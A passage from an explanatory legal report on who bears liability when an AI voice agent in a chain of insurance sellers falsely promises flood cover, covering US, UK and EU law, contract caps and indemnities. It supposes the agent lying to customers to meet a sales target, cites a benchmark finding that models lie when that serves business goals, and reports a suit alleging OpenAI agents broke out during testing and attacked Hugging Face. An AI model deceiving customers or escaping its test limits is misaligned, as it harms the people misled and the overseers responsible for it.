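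Under LeadClick's test, the insurer would not be liable while it knew nothing about the flood promises. Once it learned of them, the FTC would ask what it could have done about them. The insurer can't give the call centre orders because the two have no contract, whereas IAB Marketing hired its telemarketers itself. But the insurer decides whether to issue each policy, so if it knew that a batch of applications came from calls that promised flood cover, it could refuse them or write to the customers first. The FTC could argue that this was enough control, or that issuing the policies was direct participation. Neither case decides whether that argument would succeed against a company several contracts away.

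The test could be more dangerous for the firms in the middle. LeadClick had to give up the full $11.9 million that LeanSpa had paid it, not just its own share. It had billed LeanSpa $22 million, so at the agreed rates it owed its affiliates between $17.6 million and $19.8 million. That was more than LeanSpa had paid it. A telemarketing firm that keeps a tenth of the commission and passes on the rest could also lose far more than it earned.

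The FTC would now find it harder to get such an order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that the provision the FTC had long used to recover money directly in court does not allow this. The FTC can still seek refunds for breaches of the telemarketing rule.

### Failure to prevent fraud

Under both LeadClick's test and the telemarketing rule's ban on assistance, an insurer is not liable if it suspects nothing. But under a UK criminal offence in force since 1 September 2025, a large organisation is liable if an associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent it. As WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains, prosecutors do not have to show that anyone senior knew about the fraud. The organisation can be based anywhere if the fraud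 takes place in the UK or affects customers there.

A large organisation is one that meets at least two of these conditions in the financial year before the fraud:

- turnover above £36 million
- total assets above £18 million
- more than 250 employees

If the insurer is large enough and the flood customers live in the UK, the next question is whether the call centre is an associated person. The definition covers employees, agents and subsidiaries, and anyone else who performs services "for or on behalf of" the organisation. Under official guidance, which an NHS board in Wales reproduces in *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, such a provider counts only while it is providing those services. The call centre was selling the insurer's policies when it made the false promises, so it would meet that condition if selling them was a service for the insurer.

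This definition is broader than the test for subagency because it doesn't require the insurer to have authorised the call centre's appointment. A prosecutor could argue that selling an insurer's policies is a service on the insurer's behalf, however many contracts separate the seller from the insurer. The insurer could answer that the call centre was working for the telemarketing firm, which hired and paid it. The wording could support either reading.

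The prosecutor must also prove an intention to benefit the insurer. The call centre mainly wanted a commission, but it could earn one only by selling a policy, which brought the insurer a premium. That makes it easier to infer that the call centre intended to benefit both.

#### When no human committed fraud

The offence requires an underlying fraud, most likely fraud by false representation. A person commits this fraud by dishonestly making a false or misleading statement, knowing that it is or might be untrue, and intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Prosecutors don't have to secure that person's conviction, but they must prove the fraud to the criminal standard.

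If the call centre's manager told the voice agent to promise flood cover, the manager's own dishonesty could make the promise a fraud. But if the manager set only a sales target, and the voice agent lied to meet it without anyone noticing, then no person was dishonest and there was no fraud. The insurer can't be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud that didn't happen, however poor its procedures were. The call centre is a legal person, but a prosecutor would still need to find dishonesty among the people who ran it.

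A manager might also leave the voice agent running without checks, knowing that it sometimes makes things up. Because of the words "might be", the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the manager was certain a statement was false. WilmerHale argues that someone who understands AI's limits and approves its output without checking it may have chosen to run a real risk of misleading people, which can be evidence of dishonesty.

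Their example is a finance director who approves an AI-written announcement that the company has won a contract, knowing that the contract is unsigned. The director approved one specific false statement, whereas the call centre's manager has approved a system that will make thousands of statements, none of which the manager has read. A jury may find it much harder to decide that ordinary people would call the manager's conduct dishonest.

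The offence could therefore be least effective against the companies that automate most. Prosecutors could examine what an employee knew if that employee approved every script, but if software composes each sentence during the call, they may have only the instructions someone gave it. WilmerHale notes that stored prompts can be valuable evidence for this reason. An instruction such as "keep customers positive about water damage" could show what the manager wanted even if it didn't mention floods.

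#### Reasonable procedures

If prosecutors prove the fraud, the insurer can defend itself by showing it had reasonable procedures to prevent associated persons from committing it. WilmerHale expects investigators to ask whether the company had identified AI as a fraud risk in its statements to outsiders, who approved those statements, and what checks it required before releasing them.

The insurer in the example could not have checked a voice agent it didn't know existed, so the dispute would probably be about whether it should have known. If it had required its agency to name everyone who sells its policies, and had followed up when sales came from an unknown number, it could have a good defence even though the telemarketing firm deceived it. If it never asked who made the calls, it would have trouble describing any procedure that might have prevented the fraud.

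Under *Hossfeld*, a company's ignorance of who its subcontractors are can protect it, but the insurer could lose its defence to the UK offence through the same ignorance. This gives the insurer an incentive to find out who they are. The incentive depends on the risk that a person will commit fraud, so it is weaker if the insurer expects the deception to come only from software.

### Where US enforcement stands

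The FTC has recently narrowed its approach to companies that supply AI tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving subscribers the means to produce fake customer reviews. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from offering any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented and later became the agency's chair. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, its first step under a White House plan to remove undue burdens on AI.

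*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) gives the reasons for the outcome in Rytr's case. The original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know that subscribers would use it to break the law. These reasons are compatible with LeadClick's case, because LeadClick knew exactly what its affiliates were doing. An AI supplier that learns of a customer's fraud and continues to help can't rely much on the outcome in Rytr's case.

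The FTC also published a proposed policy statement in July 2026. As DiResta summarises it, an AI system's mistake does not necessarily breach section 5, but a company may be deceiving people if it misstates how often its system is wrong, or if the errors come from designing the system to pursue a goal that users would not expect. The proposal mainly covers companies that offer AI systems to the public. If the FTC applied the same reasoning to sales calls, it might find deception where a voice agent was designed to put sales ahead of accuracy, but not where the agent repeated an outdated brochure.

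The recent FTC cases that DiResta describes concern what people said about AI products, so they do not show how the FTC would treat a false statement that an AI agent made to a customer. In one case, Air AI, which sold conversational AI, agreed to an $18 million judgment over allegations that it had misled small businesses about likely earnings and refunds.

Ferguson came closer to addressing that question at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that he accused companies of describing AI agents as if they were people in order to avoid liability. Ferguson argued that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also thought it was too early for new laws, and said that "audit trails tell the real story".

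That reasoning is clear when one company does everything. If the insurer ran the voice agent itself, it would have chosen the software, set the sales target and collected the premiums, so it could not blame another company for the instructions. Ferguson's words fit less well if the insurer asked only for sales and the voice agent made a false statement to get them, because nobody told it to do that. But section 5 does not require intent, and the statement would still be the insurer's.

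In the actual chain, "someone" could mean several companies, because each firm instructed the next. Only the call centre, though, instructed the voice agent. Ferguson's argument shows why the call centre can't blame the software, but not why the insurer should answer for the call centre, a separate company that made its own choices. Treating the call centre as the insurer's "tool" would assume the control that the flood customers have to prove.

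The audit trail might not settle this either. Zweifel-Keegan infers from Ferguson's remarks that companies will need records of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced. If the call centre's log contains a script from the telemarketing firm with the instruction "don't raise exclusions", the log could show that the firm took part in the deception. But if the insurer's only instruction was to sell more policies, the log would show what the call centre told the voice agent and little about the insurer. The FTC would then need other evidence, such as complaints the insurer had read, to show that the insurer knew of the false promises and could have stopped them.

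## Claims against developers, vendors and resellers

If the call centre can't pay, the flood customers may turn to the reseller and the developer. Neither is part of the chain of authority that might lead to the insurer. The customers would therefore have to show that a supplier committed a wrong of its own, or find a law that makes suppliers liable without fault.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is a closely watched US case on an AI supplier's liability. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them turned him down, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its software discriminated against applicants who were African American, over 40 or disabled.

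US laws against job discrimination apply mainly to employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a supplier can be such an agent if an employer delegates to it a task employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that Workday's software took part in those decisions rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés, because courts in earlier cases had considered which function the employer delegated, not how the agent performed it. On this theory, the legal agent is the company Workday, not its software.

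Lin also explained which suppliers the theory does not cover. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The same goes for the company whose email service delivers the rejections.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about a supplier that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it to employers without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed that nobody would be liable unless the supplier was liable as an agent. Lin called this "the very gap" that the agency theory is meant to address.

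Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its software to discriminate. Even awareness of a discriminatory effect would not have been enough. The surviving claims were for disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Lin relied on a California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent "directly liable" for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf. Applicants from other states can sue under the Act because they allege that Workday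 ran the screening from its California headquarters.

These rulings decide only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In July, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) described the case as still far from a final decision on the merits. The plaintiffs may also find their case harder to prove because a magistrate judge refused in May to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

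### From rejecting applicants to selling policies

The reseller might be the call centre's legal agent in the same way. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, proposes a test based on who holds the power to decide. Under this test, a supplier whose software rejects applicants before anyone at the employer sees them is an agent. A supplier that only recommends candidates is an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendation, but not if they treat it as one factor among several.

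Under this test, the reseller looks like Workday if its product decides what to tell each customer. If the call centre wrote a fixed script and the software only read it aloud, the reseller would look more like the email provider. A product that suggests answers to human callers would fall in between, and the result would depend on how often callers changed its suggestions.

One objection is that a legal agent must be under its principal's control, and an employer using Workday can't inspect the software's decision rules. Chang replies that agency law requires only a right of control, even if the principal rarely uses it. The employer can still change the software's settings, override its results or end the contract. The call centre probably has similar rights over the voice agent.

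The theory is weaker against the developer. Chang would exclude companies that publish a model for others to download and run, because the firm that deploys it has not delegated anything to them by contract. The developer in the example has a contract with the reseller, but it covers the use of a model, not the sale of insurance.

The agency theory may add little even against the reseller. Mobley needed it because discrimination law covers only certain kinds of defendant, and Workday was not his prospective employer. Deceit has no such restriction, so a reseller that knowingly sold the call centre a voice agent designed to lie about cover could be liable without being anyone's legal agent. The gap that worried Lin is therefore smaller for sales. If the reseller was careless, calling it a legal agent would not show that it owed the customers a duty of care.

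The theory would be most useful under a consumer law that covers sellers' agents and requires no intent. California has adopted a rule of this kind for employment. Its October 2025 regulations define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, "directly or indirectly", to perform a function employers traditionally perform, including through an automated system. Similar wording in an insurance sales law might cover the reseller, despite the contracts that separate it from the insurer. Without such a law, *Mobley* would at most make the reseller an agent of the call centre. It would not supply the missing authority between the call centre and the insurer.

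Chang contrasts *Mobley* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and recognised within about 90 minutes that the answer was false. On Chang's reading, the journalist still decided what to do with the answer. The flood customers had much less chance to judge what they heard, because they did not know they needed to check it and the call centre had chosen the instructions.

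### Negligence by suppliers

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce distinguishes companies that develop general-purpose models from those that build applications on them. According to *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce thinks general-purpose developers will seldom be liable for harm from unforeseeable uses, while application developers may owe a duty if they know someone will use their product in a specific context. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports that the taskforce's draft statement applied the point about general-purpose developers to cases where nobody further down the supply chain had tested the system sufficiently for its new purpose.

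This distinction makes it easier to bring a claim against the reseller, which built a product for sales calls, than against the developer. But the developer can't assume that every false statement is unforeseeable. By late 2026, selling was an obvious use for a language model, and tests such as KnownLieBench had shown that some models lie to customers when lying serves a business goal. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, according to the taskforce's final statement, the more a system can do without people, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable for harm the system causes while operating autonomously.

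A larger obstacle is that the customers lost only money, with no injury or property damage caused by the voice agent. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. Bristows explains that English law generally allows a negligence claim for such a loss only if there was a "special relationship" in which the defendant voluntarily assumed responsibility to the claimant. The reseller promised the customers nothing, and they had probably never heard of it. They would have a better argument if the voice agent had opened each call by naming the reseller and saying that the reseller's experts had checked its advice.

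A&O Shearman note the taskforce's surprising suggestion that an application developer's software updates could support a duty of care. Suppose the reseller tells the call centre that it monitors the voice agent and will correct false answers in monthly updates. The call centre could argue that the reseller had assumed responsibility for accuracy. The customers would find this harder to argue, because the reseller made that promise to the call centre and the customers did not rely on it.

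Suppliers also have a defence if someone else deliberately misuses the AI. *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that misuse by an independent bad actor breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. If the call centre's manager ordered the voice agent to promise flood cover, the customers would have a strong claim for deceit against the call centre but a weak claim for negligence against the reseller. If the voice agent lied in pursuit of an ordinary sales target, the deceit claim could be weak and the negligence claim strong, although the customers would still have to overcome the rule on economic loss.

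### When several companies contribute to one loss

Negligence claims usually require proof that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. This can let every company escape when several faults overlap. Suppose that tests show the voice agent promises flood cover whenever at least two of these faults are present:

- The developer released a model that it knew often lied under pressure to sell.
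- The reseller left out a check that compares answers with the policy.
- The call centre set a sales target and gave no instruction to be honest.

All three faults were present during the flood calls. Any two of them would have produced the false promise, but one alone would not. The promise would therefore still have been made if the developer, the reseller or the call centre had fixed its own fault, so under the usual but-for test none of the three caused the customers' harm.

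Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the English law principle of material contribution to damage. If several parties each breached a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, it may be enough to prove that a party's breach probably made a material contribution. Courts already use this principle in claims about industrial disease and medical negligence, and the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally. The taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI.

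The principle solves a problem of causation but does not create a duty, so a reseller that had no duty to protect the customers from financial loss would not be liable however much it contributed. The customers would also need evidence that each fault probably played a part. If only one fault caused the voice agent to lie, and the customers couldn't tell from the records which one, they would not have proved that any particular company contributed.

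### The EU's Product Liability Directive

A product liability claim can succeed without proof of carelessness, but product liability law doesn't cover standalone software everywhere. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 might cover an AI-enabled fridge but probably not AI software supplied on its own. The voice agent would therefore probably fall outside the Act.

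The EU's revised directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but need not prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its rules, confirm that software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

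For the flood customers, the difficulty is again the kind of loss. Article 6 allows compensation for "only" these types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, with exceptions such as the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Pure economic loss isn't among the types of damage listed in Article 6, and under recital 24, it should not by itself trigger liability. Article 6 also covers "all material losses", such as lost earnings after an injury, but only if they result from the listed damage.

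A flood does damage property, so the customers might seem to qualify. But the voice agent did not cause the flood. It left them without the insurance money to repair what the flood had damaged. Different facts could lead to a different answer:

| What happens to the customer | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| The insurer refuses to pay for repairs | Not covered, because the false promise caused only financial loss |
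| The refusal causes a medically recognised depressive illness | The illness is a listed type of damage, but compensation would be for its consequences and not for the repairs |
| The customer cancels an order for flood barriers because of the promise, and water enters the house | Arguable, because the promise may have contributed to physical damage |
| The voice agent says it is safe to switch on the power in a flooded kitchen, and the customer is injured | Covered if the advice shows that the product was defective |

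The last three customers would still have to show a safety defect. The reseller might also point to recital 13, under which information is not a product. That recital excludes the content of digital files such as e-books, but the voice agent is software that generates its answers. The recital does not settle whether a false answer from such software is a product defect or just false information.

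Under the directive, the reseller in the kitchen example could be liable to the injured customer as the product's manufacturer, and the developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component if its model made the product defective. The customer could claim the full amount from either. Neither company could reduce what it owed the customer by pointing to the call centre's conduct or to a term in a contract. If a company failed to disclose relevant evidence when a court required it to, the court would presume that the product was defective unless the company proved otherwise.

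If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU can also be liable. When the customer can't identify a liable company in the EU, a distributor can become liable too if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. That rule is designed for long supply chains like the insurer's, but a customer whose only loss is an unpaid insurance claim can't use it.

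### The AI Liability Directive and the AI Act

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove a causal link in claims based on fault, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so EU countries' own laws on fraud and negligence still decide most claims about deception.

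The AI Act assigns duties to companies along the supply chain, but it doesn't specify who must compensate a customer. Under Article 25, a company takes over the original provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A provider of a high-risk system must also have written agreements with its component suppliers about the information and technical access it needs.

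A voice agent that sells home insurance probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that sells policies. If the call centre adapted the voice agent to set prices for health insurance, though, the call centre would become the provider and take on duties it may not have expected. Clyde & Co report that, after a postponement in 2026, most duties for standalone high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from August 2028.

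### California's AB 316

In California, a supplier cannot argue that the voice agent decided by itself to lie and that no company therefore caused the flood customers' losses. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code that took effect on 1 January 2026. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the section, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The developer, the reseller and the call centre each did at least one of those things. The section is less certain to apply to the insurer, which may not have "used" a voice agent it had never heard of.

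The law leaves other defences available, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other companies:

| What a company might argue | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The voice agent chose to promise flood cover by itself" | Barred |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that it would make this promise" | Allowed |
| "The customers would have bought the policy anyway" | Allowed |
| "The call centre's sales target was mainly to blame" | Allowed |

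A reseller that can't blame the voice agent's autonomy may still use much the same evidence, such as the agent's unpredictable behaviour, to argue that the lie was unforeseeable. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban on the autonomy defence "narrow but targeted". The law removes one defence without creating a new duty, so the customers must still prove every part of a claim such as negligence.

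AB 316 also gives no formula for dividing fault. If a jury assigned 60% of the fault for the $5 million loss to the call centre, 30% to the reseller and 10% to the developer, their shares would be $3 million, $1.5 million and $500,000. Another jury could swap the first two shares without contradicting AB 316. Indemnities could then change who pays.

### California's case against OpenAI

A developer may also run AI agents itself. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents that included an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports the allegation that 700 of the company's agents carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days during testing. The state seeks civil penalties and stronger safeguards.

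OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, so it can't blame a reseller or call centre for deploying them. The case could show what safeguards a court expects from a company that tests powerful agents, but is unlikely to settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customers. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its AI. That allegation concerns the company's own public statements, not what an AI agent told a customer.

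## How contracts and insurance divide the loss

Whichever company pays the flood customers will try to recover the money from the others. In the insurer's chain, the contracts limit each supplier's liability so tightly that the company that pays first bears most of the loss.

### The terms that move a loss

A company can normally bring a contract claim only against the company it contracted with. The insurer can claim from the sales agency, but not from the telemarketing firm, the call centre or the reseller. The agency can then claim from the telemarketing firm, and so on down to the developer. English law allows a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce it, but the insurer could hardly have negotiated that right in a contract it didn't know about.

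A company can claim against its supplier under their contract only if the supplier has broken a promise in it. One such promise is a warranty, which guarantees that something is true or will meet a stated standard. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement, in which a developer warrants that its AI will reach a certain level of accuracy. If the AI falls short, the developer has broken the contract, however careful it was. So if the reseller had warranted that the voice agent would describe cover correctly in 99% of calls, and it did so in only 95%, the call centre would not need to prove negligence. If the reseller instead uses a disclaimer, supplying the voice agent's answers "as is", it promises nothing about their accuracy.

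An indemnity lists the losses that the supplier will cover, so a claim can depend on its wording. The agency might agree to cover sums that the insurer is "legally liable to pay" to customers. If the insurer is not liable for the call centre's promises, as *Hossfeld* suggests, but compensates the customers anyway to protect its reputation, the agency could refuse to reimburse it. Even where the indemnity applies, a liability cap may limit how much the agency pays.

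### The $5 million loss, one contract at a time

Suppose a court orders the insurer to pay the customers $5 million. Each supplier has agreed to indemnify the company that hired it against losses from false sales statements, up to one year's fees. (These caps replace the $3 million indemnity in the earlier example.) The annual fees are $1.2 million for the agency, $400,000 for the telemarketing firm, $150,000 for the call centre, $40,000 for the reseller and $10,000 for the developer.

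| Company | Pays | Recovers from the next company | Keeps | Keeps if the telemarketing firm is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $5,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $3,800,000 | $3,800,000 |
| Sales agency | $1,200,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Telemarketing firm | $400,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Call centre | $150,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 | $0 |
| Reseller | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
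| Developer | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

Each company in the middle bears the difference between its own cap and the cap of the company below it. The shares depend on prices rather than fault. The insurer bears 76% of the loss although it never knew about the voice agent, while the call centre, which ran the agent, bears about 2%.

The last column assumes that the telemarketing firm has no assets and that nobody pursues its claim against the call centre. The agency then bears the full $1.2 million loss, and the three companies below the telemarketing firm pay nothing, even if one of them caused the false promises.

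A liquidator, who collects an insolvent company's assets for its creditors, might still claim the $150,000 from the call centre, but that money would be shared among all the creditors. If they were owed $2 million in total, the agency's $400,000 would be a fifth of the debts, so it would receive $30,000 before costs. The call centre, the reseller and the developer would bear the same amounts as before, but most of the money would go to creditors who had nothing to do with the flood calls.

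The agency could also look for someone else who can pay. In England, a 2010 statute lets people with a claim against an insolvent company claim directly from its liability insurer, but the policy's conditions still apply. In *Makin v Protec Security Group* (2025), summarised in Covington's *Insurance Recovery UK EMEA Case Law Snapshot 2025* (2026), the company had not notified its insurer as the policy required, so the insurer could refuse to pay. If the telemarketing firm ignored the first complaints about flood cover, the agency might lose its claim on the policy for the same reason.

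If the firm's owner personally lied to the agency, the agency could sue the owner. Law Gazette's *Banking law* describes a case in which Standard Chartered Bank sued a Mr Mehra over a fraudulent statement made on behalf of the company Oakprime. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held Mehra personally liable and refused to reduce the damages for the bank's own carelessness. In Delaware, according to Mondaq's *Contractual Limits on Liability Only Go So Far in Delaware*, a contract term that bars claims against third parties does not protect a third party that helped with the deception.

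The division also depends on whom the customers sue first. If they win $5 million from the call centre, it can recover only $40,000 from the reseller and has no indemnity from the companies above it. The call centre would have to pay the remaining $4.96 million itself, far more than it is likely to have, so the customers would probably bear most of the loss.

### Contribution claims

A company that has paid more than its share can sometimes recover money without a contract. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets it seek a contribution from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. The court divides the loss as it considers just, given each company's responsibility.

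This would let the insurer bypass the agency and claim directly from the call centre. If a court held both liable to the customers and put the call centre's share at 70%, the call centre would owe the insurer $3.5 million. The $150,000 cap would not apply, because the call centre agreed it with the telemarketing firm, not with the insurer or the customers. But the call centre earns $150,000 a year from the work, so it is unlikely to have $3.5 million.

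A contribution claim against the reseller or the developer would probably fail. Only a company that is liable to the customers has to contribute, and these two probably owed the customers no duty to protect them from purely financial loss. The insurer also can't easily use a contribution claim to get more than $1.2 million from the agency, because the Act leaves in force contract terms that regulate contribution.

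### Whether a cap holds when someone lied

In *HIH Casualty and General Insurance Ltd v Chase Manhattan Bank* (2003), the bank had financed films and wanted insurance in case they earned too little to repay it. A broker arranged the policies, allegedly by making fraudulent statements and holding back a report that suggested the films would not make a profit. The bank relied on a clause under which it had "no liability of any nature" for information that others, including the broker, had provided.

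In *HIH*, the House of Lords held that a company cannot exclude liability for its own fraud in persuading someone to make a contract. It left open whether a company can exclude liability for its agent's fraud. The majority found that this would at least require "clear and unmistakeable terms", which the bank's clause lacked (CMS, *TCC upholds exclusion of liability for fraudulent breaches of contract*). Neyers (2003), in *New HL Case*, notes that three judges thought a clear enough clause might work, while Lord Hobhouse thought that policy and logic ruled it out. Courts may never have to decide, since few companies would openly agree to let the other side's agent defraud them. The judgment called such an agreement "extraordinarily unlikely".

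*HIH* concerned lies that led someone to make a contract. The voice agent lied later, while the call centre was doing the work, and it deceived customers rather than the telemarketing firm. English courts have been more willing to let companies limit liability for dishonesty while a contract is being carried out. In *Photo Production*, which CMS also discuss, a security firm's guard deliberately set fire to the factory the firm was supposed to protect, and a contract term still shielded the firm from liability.

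A more recent decision, *Innovate Pharmaceuticals Limited v University of Portsmouth Higher Education Corporation* (ter Haar, 2024), goes further. It concerned a claim for more than £100 million over a university's research paper on a new form of aspirin. The company that owned the drug alleged that errors in the paper were dishonest. The contract excluded lost profits and capped most other claims at £1 million, except for fraudulent misrepresentation. The judge found no dishonesty, but according to CMS he held that these limits would apply even to a dishonest breach by the university itself. CMS call this apparently unprecedented and find it hard to reconcile with *HIH*, so other courts may not follow it.

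If they do, the telemarketing firm might recover only $150,000 from the call centre even if the call centre's manager had ordered the voice agent to promise flood cover.

The result would be different if the telemarketing firm had won its contract by telling the agency "We make every call ourselves" while planning to pass the calls on. Under *HIH*, the firm could not rely on its $400,000 cap if that lie caused the agency's loss. It would owe the agency the full $1.2 million and, after recovering $150,000 from the call centre, would bear $1.05 million of the loss. The insurer would still bear $3.8 million, because its contract is with the agency, which told no lie.

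#### Abry Partners v F&W Acquisition

Delaware law, which many US companies choose for their contracts, allows contracts to give more protection from liability for reckless false statements. The private equity firm ABRY bought a publisher for $500 million under a contract that limited claims over false statements to $20 million. ABRY alleged that the seller and the publisher's managers had inflated earnings, for example by shipping July's magazines in June, and that the business was worth about $400 million.

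Strine (2006), in *ABRY Partners V, L.P. v. F&W Acquisition LLC*, held that the cap would fail if the seller had lied in the contract or had known that the publisher's statements in it were false. The cap would hold if the managers had lied without the seller's knowledge, or if the seller had been merely reckless. Strine reasoned that companies can legitimately bargain over how thoroughly a seller checks its statements, but that there is no sound economic justification for letting it lie. He acknowledged that the American Law Institute's Restatement of Contracts would not protect a reckless seller either. He limited the exception to lies partly because he feared that judges and juries would mistake lesser faults for serious ones.

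The Delaware Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Express Scripts* (2021). Mayer Brown (2021) explain that companies may agree to allow claims only for deliberate fraud, so the buyer bears the risk that the seller was reckless. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Contractual Limitation on Liability Provision* cautions that the court has not expressly adopted *ABRY*, though it seems to approve of its reasoning. Both cases involved experienced companies that negotiated their terms. Strine noted that Delaware courts had been stricter about standard wording imposed on weaker parties, which could help a small call centre.

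To apply these rules to the insurer's claim, suppose the agency's contract states that only firms the insurer has approved will call customers:

| What happened | Agency's cap in English law | Agency's cap in Delaware law |
|---|---|---|
| The voice agent lied to meet a sales target, and no person knew | Holds, if it passes any test of reasonableness | Holds |
| The call centre's manager ordered the lie, and the agency knew nothing | Probably holds, depending on the wording | Holds |
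| The agency made its statement to win the contract, not caring whether it was true | Probably fails, because recklessness can amount to fraud | Can hold |
| The agency made its statement to win the contract, knowing it was false | Fails | Fails |

If the cap doesn't apply, the agency could owe the insurer the full $5 million. But if the voice agent deceived someone without any person intending it, no person was dishonest, so the caps still apply. Liability caps may therefore protect a supplier more reliably when its software deceives someone than when its employees do.

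#### Exceptions to a cap

CMS suggests that companies exclude deliberate or fraudulent breaches from their liability caps. The wording of these exceptions matters more when AI does the selling. If no person committed fraud, an exception for "fraud" would not help the insurer, but one for "false statements to customers, whether or not anyone intended them" would.

A broad fraud exception can also make an innocent company liable above its cap. Foley & Lardner warn that, after the Delaware case *EMSI Acquisition v. Contrarian Funds*, sellers of a business may face claims above their cap for fraud that its managers committed without the sellers' knowledge. If the agency agreed that its cap would not apply to "fraud by anyone involved in sales", it could owe $5 million because of the call centre manager's secret order.

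#### Other limits on contract claims

Proof of a deliberate lie can weaken a contract claim in another way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal Holds Fraudsters' Intervention Broke Chain of Causation* describes *Logix Aero v Siam Aero* (2026), in which a buyer lost money to fraudsters and blamed the seller for breaking a confidentiality clause. The English court held that, even if the seller had broken the clause, the fraud broke the causal link between that breach and the loss. An exception applies if the defendant had a duty to protect the claimant against that type of fraud. Hill Dickinson's *Ruling confirms no liability for confidentiality breach* (2026) adds that a confidentiality clause creates such a duty only if it does so explicitly.

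The telemarketing firm could therefore argue that the call centre manager's fraud, not the secret handover, caused the agency's loss. A clause that only banned subcontracting might allow that argument, but a promise to prevent callers from misdescribing the policy would make it much weaker.

English law also requires some caps to be reasonable, including those in a supplier's standard terms and those that limit liability for negligence. In the Portsmouth case, the limits passed this test because the parties had equal bargaining power, a lawyer had negotiated the contract and the university charged little. But the test may not protect a foreign company if English law governs its contract only because the parties chose it. Solicitors Journal's *Convrgnt v Kennedys Dubai* reports a 2026 ruling that left a law firm's £3 million cap in place against a Dubai construction company for that reason.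 If the call centre and the telemarketing firm are both abroad, the test might not apply to their cap either.

### What AI vendors' contracts provide

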